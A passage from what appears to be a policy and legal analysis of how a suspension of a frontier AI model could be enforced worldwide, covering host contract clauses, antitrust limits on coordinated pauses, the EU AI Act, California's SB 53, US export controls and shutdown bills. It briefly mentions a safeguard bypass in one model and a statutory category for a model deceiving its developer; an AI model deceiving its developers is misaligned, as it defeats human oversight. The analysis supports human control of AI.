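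> *Illustration:* The Host shall not supply the Model to any reseller or operator that has not accepted this clause in writing. Each reseller and operator shall stop by the same deadline as the Host.

Contracts need to define the model carefully. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a clause that named only Fable 5 would have left Mythos 5 running. Customers may have fine-tuned copies, which they have trained further on their own data and may have renamed. A host may also keep backups, as well as cached copies that make a service faster.

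> *Illustration:* "Model" means the weights listed in the Schedule and any weights made from them by copying, compression or further training, under any name.

The host should disable these copies without deleting them. Deletion would turn a temporary suspension into something close to a withdrawal, and could destroy evidence that investigators need. A cache of old answers is usually less dangerous than a copy of the model, but the host should switch it off if it would keep giving users the harmful material that caused the suspension.

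A fallback model makes the arrangement easier to accept. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that customers in safety-critical work prepare to switch to an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Customers need to test the switch beforehand, since an older model that can process less text at once will fail on long prompts. The parties also need to check that the fallback does not share the suspended model's flaw. Anthropic reported in June that every other model it tested could produce the demonstration that had led to the suspension of Fable 5. If that flaw had been serious, moving customers to one of those models would not have reduced the risk.

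Last, the clause has to set out how a suspension ends. O'Brien and colleagues want a very high bar for bringing back a model that could cause a catastrophe, with outside experts testing the repair. They also warn that promises of minimum uptime can push a developer to restore a dangerous model too early, so those promises should not apply during a suspension. The host also needs some assurance that the developer will not leave the suspension unresolved forever.

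> *Illustration:* The parties shall review the suspension every 14 days. The Host may restore the Model once the order ends or the Independent Evaluator confirms the repair, but only with the safeguards the Developer then requires. After 90 days the Host may end its purchase commitments for the Model.

A contract might also fix in advance what a host owes for each hour of delay, but even a large payment would not switch off the model.

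### Whether hosts and competitors would sign

Most cloud hosts compete with the developers whose models they sell. Google builds Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft also build their own models. They may still accept a clause that lets a competitor switch off part of their business, because they want the competitor's model in their catalogues. All three offer Anthropic's Covered Models on Anthropic's conditions. They might also want a similar clause to protect their own models when other companies run them. A host's more reasonable worry is that a developer would use a safety suspension to win a commercial dispute, and the narrow triggers and outside check are there to prevent that.

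Customers may be harder to persuade, because if one developer suspends its model for safety reasons and its competitors don't, customers can move to the competitors. O'Brien and colleagues thought this might make developers reluctant to act. One of their suggestions is a fund like the mutual insurance clubs in which shipowners pool large losses. Developers could pay into the fund, which would cover part of a member's losses when it has to pull a model. The fund would need strict rules on membership and payment, or companies would join only when they expected to claim.

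A developer can put a suspension clause in its own contracts without its competitors' agreement. This is enough if the danger is specific to one model, such as stolen weights or an unusual fault. It does much less if several companies sell models with the same dangerous ability, because users who lose one model can turn to another. In that case, competitors would have to act together.

Some AI executives supported joint action in the autumn of 2026. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of Amodei's proposal within hours. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix unsafe products because customers won't buy them. The executives who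 agreed had endorsed only a general idea, which is much easier than signing a contract that could take a profitable model off the market.

### The competition-law risk

The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, without examining their effects or considering justifications. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

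A suspension clause between one developer and one host carries fairly low antitrust risk, because American courts normally apply the rule of reason to restrictions between a supplier and its distributor. The risk is higher if the host uses the arrangement to coordinate its competing models with the developer's.

Agreements between developers carry more antitrust risk. Felstead examines the four versions of coordinated pausing and finds little risk where each company truly decides alone. A contract among competitors to pause carries a considerable risk of per se condemnation, because it limits what they develop and sell. The risk of using a shared auditor falls somewhere between the two. A developer's duty to pause because a competitor's model failed still looks like a limit on output, but independent tests with no room for discretion would help the case for applying the rule of reason.

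Existing law offers limited antitrust protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that courts will judge joint research and the work of standards bodies under the rule of reason. However, its protection for joint ventures excludes agreements that restrict the distribution or provision of a product, and a joint promise to withdraw models is such an agreement. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific risk, with a time limit and a review. Regulators could also issue guidance, but he notes that private parties could still sue.

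In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) adds that the alleged victims are paying subscribers. These are only allegations, but subscribers who lost access to a suspended model could bring a similar case.

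Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The request has met much suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep out new ones. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any AI company with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors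 to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreed delay to new capabilities needs special protection.

How the companies describe their agreement also matters. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about writing safety protocols together, with later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, thinks the law already protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe, under a doctrine that allows restrictions needed for a legitimate joint project. That argument seems much stronger for a shared shutdown procedure than for a promise to withdraw competing models, and no court has yet applied it to either.

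The safest joint project would be a standard clause that each company is free to adopt or not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could organize the work, since its members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. They could agree on how a host proves a shutdown and how to describe a vulnerability, without discussing prices or release dates. Each developer would still decide alone when to suspend its model. The standard should also be a minimum that companies are free to exceed. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

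A standard clause of this kind would not make competitors withdraw similar models at the same time. If they agreed by contract to do that, they would run the antitrust risk that Felstead describes, though he notes that they could comply with a law requiring it without violating antitrust law.

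## The view that only a statute can make suspensions hold

A law that required companies to suspend a dangerous model would solve an incentive problem as well as the antitrust problem. A contractual duty to stop depends on the developer and the host, and both usually earn money for as long as the model runs. People who think only a statute can make suspensions hold argue that neither company will reliably enforce a promise that costs them both money. The argument is strong, but the statutes in force by December 2026 fall well short of the law its supporters want.

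### Why the parties might let a promise lapse

Suppose a host has promised to stop a model within four hours of a safety notice, and an outside evaluator then finds that the model helps users design a dangerous pathogen. The host's customers protest, and the host asks the developer for two more weeks. The developer has reason to agree, because it takes a share of the host's sales and wants the host to promote its next model. An email is enough, since the party entitled to a contractual promise can generally waive it. They can also drop the clause when they renew the contract. Supply agreements are mostly confidential, so outsiders may never learn of either decision. The people the pathogen would endanger have no say in these decisions and generally can't sue on the contract.

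A regulator doesn't profit from the model's sales, and the companies can't agree between themselves to change a statute. A statute also protects a host that obeys it. If Brazilian law requires a host to take down a popular model, the host has a good defence against customers who demand compensation. If the host takes it down because it promised an American supplier it would, it may be breaching its contracts with those customers. A statute can even bind companies that never signed anything, such as one running stolen weights.

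The June suspension gives this view some support, since persuasion did not get Anthropic to pull Fable 5 and a formal directive did.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause developing and deploying a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed the change to Business Insider and blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

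Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the new version. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models. The policy adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

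The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and contains two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make a strong case of their own, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. "Highly capable" roughly means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Below that level, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

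In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought it better to give them up openly than to break them silently.

The episode shows that even a company that takes safety seriously may drop a voluntary promise when it becomes burdensome. It is weaker evidence about contracts, because Anthropic made the pledge to the public and could change it with the approval of its own board, after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. A developer needs the host's agreement to remove the host's duty to stop, though the host will rarely object. The pledge also concerned new models, which have no customers yet. Switching off a model that businesses already use is usually harder, so the temptation to waive a suspension clause could be greater.

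Anthropic's policy assigns an officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. That review could protect a suspension clause if the policy required one. The policy's two promises to delay do not address copies that a host is already running.

Anthropic partly agrees with the case for legislation. It says in its policy that the best way to carry out its safety recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers. If this oversight comes through national regulation, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence.

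### European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general power to suspend a frontier model. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National authorities handle most other cases, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*.

The AI Office can first evaluate a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the office may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that the evaluation found, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". If the provider ignores the request, Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine the provider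 up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products built on models, and its definitions differ from the ordinary meanings of the words. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while recall means getting a system back from the businesses that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, the Commission would need a recall to stop copies that are already running.

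Article 93 addresses providers. Claude's provider is Anthropic, and AWS does not become the provider by running Claude on Bedrock. The Commission would write to Anthropic, which would have to get AWS to act, as it did in June. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the Act's definition of making a model available on the market, which covers only supply for distribution or use on the EU market. Article 93 also doesn't provide for recognising a suspension made elsewhere. A foreign suspension might lead the AI Office to open an evaluation, but the Commission would still have to make its own case. The Commission couldn't have used the power in June, because Article 93 came into force on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

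The Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If the provider of such a system has reason to think it breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and tell its distributors and business users. A business using such a system must suspend its use if it finds that the system endangers people. These duties can bind companies further down the supply chain, which makes them more useful than Article 93 for this purpose. They can also bind a company outside the EU if people in the EU use what its system produces. But they apply to the finished product, so a cloud company that only hosts the underlying model may have no duty. A foreign regulator's order may be a good reason to suspect a fault, but it doesn't trigger the duties by itself.

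Lawmakers, like companies, can also change a safety rule that they decide is too burdensome, though lawmakers have to make that decision in public. The high-risk duties, for example, were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

A voluntary Code of Practice accompanies the Act and includes a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Developers that sign this chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to take steps such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. This promise is closer to a safety suspension than anything in Anthropic's policy, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, but the code covers them as developers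 of their own models. It doesn't make AWS the guarantor of Anthropic's promises, and a foreign suspension doesn't by itself oblige a signatory to act.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it if its annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, is above $500 million. If such a developer wrote a worldwide suspension procedure into its framework, it would be legally required to follow that procedure, and the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty if it didn't.

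But the developer can rewrite the framework. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic removed a pause pledge from its own policy, which is separate from the document it keeps for its legal duties, and explained why. It could have removed such a pledge from a framework under this law in much the same way.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, and most of its categories require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals the weights. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An evaluator's discovery that a model could help build a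 weapon is probably not an incident if nobody has used the model for that. The bypass that led to the Fable 5 suspension was not an incident either, as far as the public evidence shows.

California came closer to reaching cloud hosts in 2024 with an earlier bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely, and companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 dropped both requirements, and its definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only host someone else's model.

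New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic groups it with SB 53 as a law that requires frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Such a law makes a developer's promises easier to see, but it gives a foreign host no reason to switch a model off.

### American export controls

American export controls have the longest reach of the existing instruments. They can cover American goods, software and technology after these leave the United States. Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a re-export and may need an American licence. If an American developer had delivered controlled weights to a host in Brazil, the host might need such a licence to copy them to a data centre in Argentina.

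Running the weights where they already are is a harder case. The Commerce Department had traditionally held that a customer who uses software over the internet, without receiving a copy, doesn't receive an export of it. The June directive was much broader, since it covered people who could only send prompts to the model. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control any system that passes prompts, code or other data to a restricted model, including autonomous agents. Under this approach, Commerce might argue that a Brazilian host needs a licence to serve an American model to Brazilian customers. Anthropic complied with the directive, so the episode did not settle whether that argument would succeed.

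Washington can also put pressure on a host by restricting its access to chips. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that can't receive specified American exports without a licence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department added seven South-East Asian companies on 23 November 2026, including Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. A week earlier the department had issued an interim rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Both measures concern chips, and neither suspends a model. But a host that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips would think carefully before ignoring an American request.

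Enforcement can still be uneven. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. If the report is right, a regulator may also hesitate when enforcement would hurt a powerful company, which weakens the contrast between regulators and companies.

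Export controls also serve only American policy. If Japan suspended a model that the United States thought was safe, the Commerce Department would have no duty to help Japan stop a host in Brazil from running it.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The American government has mostly asked developers to cooperate voluntarily. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, though Newsday reported that participation is voluntary. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes as voluntary.

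The accord has four layers. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies don't share a government-appointed auditor or a testing method. The signatories promise to fix any problems these checks find, which could in principle mean suspending a model, but none of the layers mentions suspension or foreign orders.

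The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* lists Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. Amazon and Microsoft, which own two of the three big clouds that offer Claude, are not on the list. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, but a law that copied its four layers would still contain no duty to stop.

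Several bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary would first have to find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, although a provisional order could come sooner. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside auditors. The bill text published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026) would require an auditor that found such a risk to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The emergency power is aimed at developers, so it would presumably affect a host only through the host's supplier.

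According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. The bill might reach a large cloud host, because one of its tests concerns an operator that offers the system to others, but the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old when Anthropic suspended it, so on this description the bill might not have covered the model that prompted the first worldwide suspension.

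Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were also negotiating a draft bill in September that would let the federal government block unsafe models. None of these proposals had become law by early December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the incoming Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the timing uncertain because a Republican president would have to sign them.

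Congress could also weaken the state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding substantive obligations in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in force, but Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

### A case that falls between the statutes

Suppose an American developer has licensed a model to a hosting company in Brazil. The host runs its own copy, serves only Brazilian customers and has no business or assets in Europe. The AI Office evaluates the model and finds that it gives real help to people designing pathogens. The Commission then requests a recall under Article 93. Neither Brazil nor the United States has issued an order. The developer accepts the finding and wants the model turned off everywhere.

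| Instrument | What the developer has to do | What the Brazilian host has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 93 of the AI Act | Recall the model from the EU market | Nothing |
| The Act's high-risk duties, once they apply | Nothing, unless it also provides a high-risk system in the EU | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | If it signed, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary | Nothing |
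| California's SB 53 | Follow its own published framework | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Follow its duties as a frontier developer | Nothing |
| US export controls | Nothing new until Commerce acts | Nothing new until Commerce acts |
| White House accord | If it signed, make sure the problem is fixed | Nothing |
| Hosting contract with a duty to stop | Send the notice | Stop by the deadline |

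Only the contract makes it a legal wrong for the host to keep running the suspended model, so without a clause requiring the host to stop, the developer has no claim to take to court. The clause would have to cover an order that affects only Europe, and a Brazilian court might still decline to enforce it.

The result changes if the United States orders the suspension. The Commerce Department could then argue that its rules still apply to the American weights in Brazil, and could threaten the host's supply of chips even if that argument was weak. Few other governments have comparable control over the supply of chips. Contracts therefore matter most when another government suspends a model, or when the developer acts on its own.

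The case also shows why critics distrust contracts. Suppose the developer disagreed with the Commission or wanted to keep its Brazilian revenue. It could recall the model in Europe, leave the Brazilian copy running and never invoke the clause. Article 93 would not stop it, because Brazil is outside the EU market. A contract can therefore cover what the statutes leave out only while the developer is willing to enforce it.

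### Statutes stop at borders too

A Brazilian statute would solve the problem in Brazil, but the developer would need similar statutes in Argentina, India and everywhere else a host might hold the weights. Even if every country had one, each regulator might wait for its own evidence before making an order, and a host could move the model to a country with a slower regulator. To make one suspension hold in many countries, governments would have to agree to recognise one another's decisions, or at least respond to them quickly.

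The EU already has a system like this among its own members. If a national authority restricts a high-risk system and neither the Commission nor another member state's authority objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. Authorities in the other member states must then take appropriate steps, such as withdrawing the system from their markets. If anyone objects, the Commission decides. This is close to full recognition, but it works because the members share one statute and have an institution that can settle disputes. It does not cover suspensions ordered outside the EU, such as in Washington or Tokyo.

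Aviation offers a model for countries that share less. Under Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty governing international civil aviation, the country responsible for an aircraft's design must send mandatory safety information to the countries where such aircraft are registered. Those countries make the final decision, but they must either adopt the information directly or assess it and take appropriate action.

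An AI treaty could copy this rule. The developer's home country would send a suspension notice, and countries with hosts would have to adopt it or assess it by a deadline. But governments know where airliners are because each one has to be on a register. No equivalent register shows where companies run a model's weights, so a government might not know which hosts to contact. The home regulator may also be slow. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States, the country that had certified it.

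Secrecy would be another obstacle. By Anthropic's account, the June directive gave no specifics, so a Japanese regulator that had received it would have had nothing to assess and could only have trusted the Americans or ignored them. Anthropic's call for shared standards of evidence matters because regulators can't respond to one another's findings unless they agree on what a finding has to contain.

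Existing AI agreements are much weaker. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. The parties must also cooperate, but they don't have to apply one another's bans. Several governments' AI safety institutes have tested models together through an international network. The test results could give a regulator good reason to act, but the network can't order anyone to suspend a model.

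Even without further agreement between governments, a national law can reach foreign hosts indirectly, by controlling what the developer puts in its contracts. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. If that covered copies on other companies' machines, a developer that delivers weights to a Brazilian host would have to build in a remote control or get the host to promise to stop. The Commission might already be able to achieve something similar. Article 93 lets it make binding the commitments a provider offers during talks about a systemic risk, and a provider could offer to put a duty to stop in all its hosting contracts.

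This would answer part of the objection to contracts, because a developer that waived the clause would risk a penalty from its regulator. But the host would still owe its duty only to the developer. If the host refused to stop, the developer would have to enforce the contract in Brazil.

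## The view that hosts should not obey foreign suspensions automatically

A Brazilian host may have a good reason to refuse a foreign order to stop a model, though it may also be protecting its revenue. The order could be a mistake, or a government could be retaliating against the developer. Brazilian users had no say in it, and losing the model suddenly could hurt some of them. People who hold this third view think a host should treat a foreign suspension as a reason to investigate the danger, and should keep the model off only if someone in its own country finds the suspension justified. Their view covers what hosts should promise, and what a host should do if it has promised nothing. They don't claim that a host may break its own country's law or a promise it has already made.

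### Mistaken and political orders

The June 2026 order shows that a host may have little evidence for judging whether a suspension is justified. Anthropic received a letter without specifics, and the government lifted its controls 18 days later. If Anthropic was right that the bypass exposed nothing important, AWS switched off a useful model in Stockholm for no good reason. Anthropic had an obvious interest in believing the bypass was minor, but a host would have had no way to check the government's claim either.

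The order may also have been political. Fortune (2026) suggested that it had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) raises the possibility that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too and used export controls to do it. If so, the order named foreigners only because export law is about foreigners.

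Much of the suspicion dates from an earlier dispute. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and talks about a wider deployment broke down that September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which bars contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. The label had traditionally been used for foreign adversaries.

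Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different statute. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but held that the label depends on what Anthropic does, not why, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised.

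Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because the full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

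The Pentagon dispute is fairly weak evidence about the June order, because a different department issued that order under a different law, and Amazon's researchers had found a bypass. But the dispute shows that a government can act against an AI company for reasons a judge later finds unlawful. The Californian judgment came nearly six months after the designation, while the whole June suspension lasted under three weeks. A rule that let hosts ignore politically motivated orders would therefore be useless in an emergency, because nobody would know in time which orders those were. Hosts need a test they can apply quickly, such as whether anyone has shown them evidence of a danger.

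A foreign government could also use the appeals court's reasoning. The Pentagon did not want to depend on a supplier that could change the model against the Pentagon's wishes. A hospital in Lyon that uses Claude has the same worry, and also has to worry that the American government can give the supplier orders. A worldwide duty to stop running suspended models would make both worries worse.

### British and European reactions

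British and European governments complained mainly that they had no say. A Fortune (2026) article from 16 June quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, saw implications for defence and, according to the Estonian outlet am.ee (2026), pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips. The Next Web reported that Britain asked the Trump administration for an exemption and did not get one.

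The European Commission said that US export controls should not discriminate against partners (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). The EU's own cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also lost access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that the EU had to negotiate with the White House, not the company that makes the models, to get them back. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run the AI it relies on without another country's permission.

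Almost none of these critics asked hosts to disobey. They wanted European models, more European computing power or guaranteed access to American models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned that having the data centres on French soil "would not suffice" to stop someone activating a kill switch on American services, though it might help France negotiate. The argument that hosts should decide for themselves whether to comply is therefore mostly an inference from the complaints. The inference is reasonable because a host that obeys every American order gives European governments no chance to object before their citizens lose the service.

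The harm in June was probably small, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days. AI Frontiers argued that most European businesses didn't need the most capable Anthropic models, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable, and that American AI was not yet deeply embedded in public administration. Older cases, none involving AI, better show what a sudden cut-off can do.

### Three earlier cut-offs

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch bank owned by Russia's Alfa-Bank. After the United States put sanctions on both in April 2022, suppliers including Microsoft stopped serving the Dutch bank, and it lost its email. A court declared it bankrupt on 22 April, about two weeks after the sanctions. Other banks had also stopped dealing with it, so Microsoft alone did not cause the collapse. The Dutch deposit guarantee scheme had to compensate the bank's depositors, who had nothing to do with the reason for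 the sanctions.

The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), in February 2025. That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. But Microsoft said that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. It is unclear from this statement who disconnected him or whether the court agreed to it. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative. The French AI and Digital Council says that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom the United States also sanctioned, has lost access to American digital services.

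The Nayara Energy case comes closest to a host recognising a foreign suspension. Nayara, which is 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft, runs a large oil refinery in India. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft cut off the company's email and other services. Neither India nor the United States had ordered this, and Nayara complained that an American company was applying European rules to an Indian one. Microsoft has European subsidiaries that must obey EU sanctions, so it may have had less choice than Nayara claimed. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled on whether the cut-off was lawful.

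| Customer | Who imposed the measure | What the customer lost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | United States | Email and other services, along with its banking partners | Bankruptcy |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | United States | His Microsoft email account | He changed provider, and the court later chose new software |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | European Union | Email and other services | Microsoft restored them within about eight days |

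In all three cases the sanctions targeted a particular person or company. A model suspension affects every user, but each user usually loses less. A company that loses its email loses its records and its contact with customers, while one that loses Fable 5 can often send the same prompts to another model. Switching will become harder as businesses build systems that work properly only with one model. The Nayara case also shows that a supplier may reverse its decision quickly when a customer can sue in its home country.

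### Promises to resist

Some hosts have promised to contest some suspension orders rather than recognise them. On 30 April 2025 Microsoft promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, making it binding on Microsoft and all its subsidiaries. Brad Smith, the company's president, announced the promise to an Atlantic Council audience in Brussels and said he thought such an order "exceedingly unlikely".

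Microsoft has promised to fight an order in court, not to disobey it. If it loses, it plans to rely on European partners to keep services running. It said it would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use them. A year later, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) reported in *One year on* that the commitment was now legally binding in those government contracts. Microsoft had also made a crisis agreement with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP that runs Microsoft's technology for the German public sector.

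Neither announcement mentions orders against another company's AI model, and the June order would have fallen outside the commitment as Microsoft described it. The government had ordered Anthropic, not Microsoft, to stop. The order covered two models, and Microsoft's European data centres could keep operating. Private companies would not have benefited anyway, because the contracts are with governments. A government might argue that "cloud operations" includes every model Microsoft offers, but that reading would fit Claude poorly, because Claude in Foundry still ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure when Microsoft published its update in April 2026, as a customer complained in *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026).

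Anthropic's models are also an exception to Microsoft's other European promises. Microsoft lets European customers keep their data within what it calls the EU Data Boundary, but Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint processes data outside it. According to documentation from around the start of 2026, Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365 were switched off by default for customers in the EU and Britain and unavailable in sovereign clouds, which are built to keep data and operations under local control. Under the continuity plan, a European partner could restart Microsoft's software from the copies of its code in Switzerland, but Microsoft can't give anyone the right to run Claude without Anthropic's consent.

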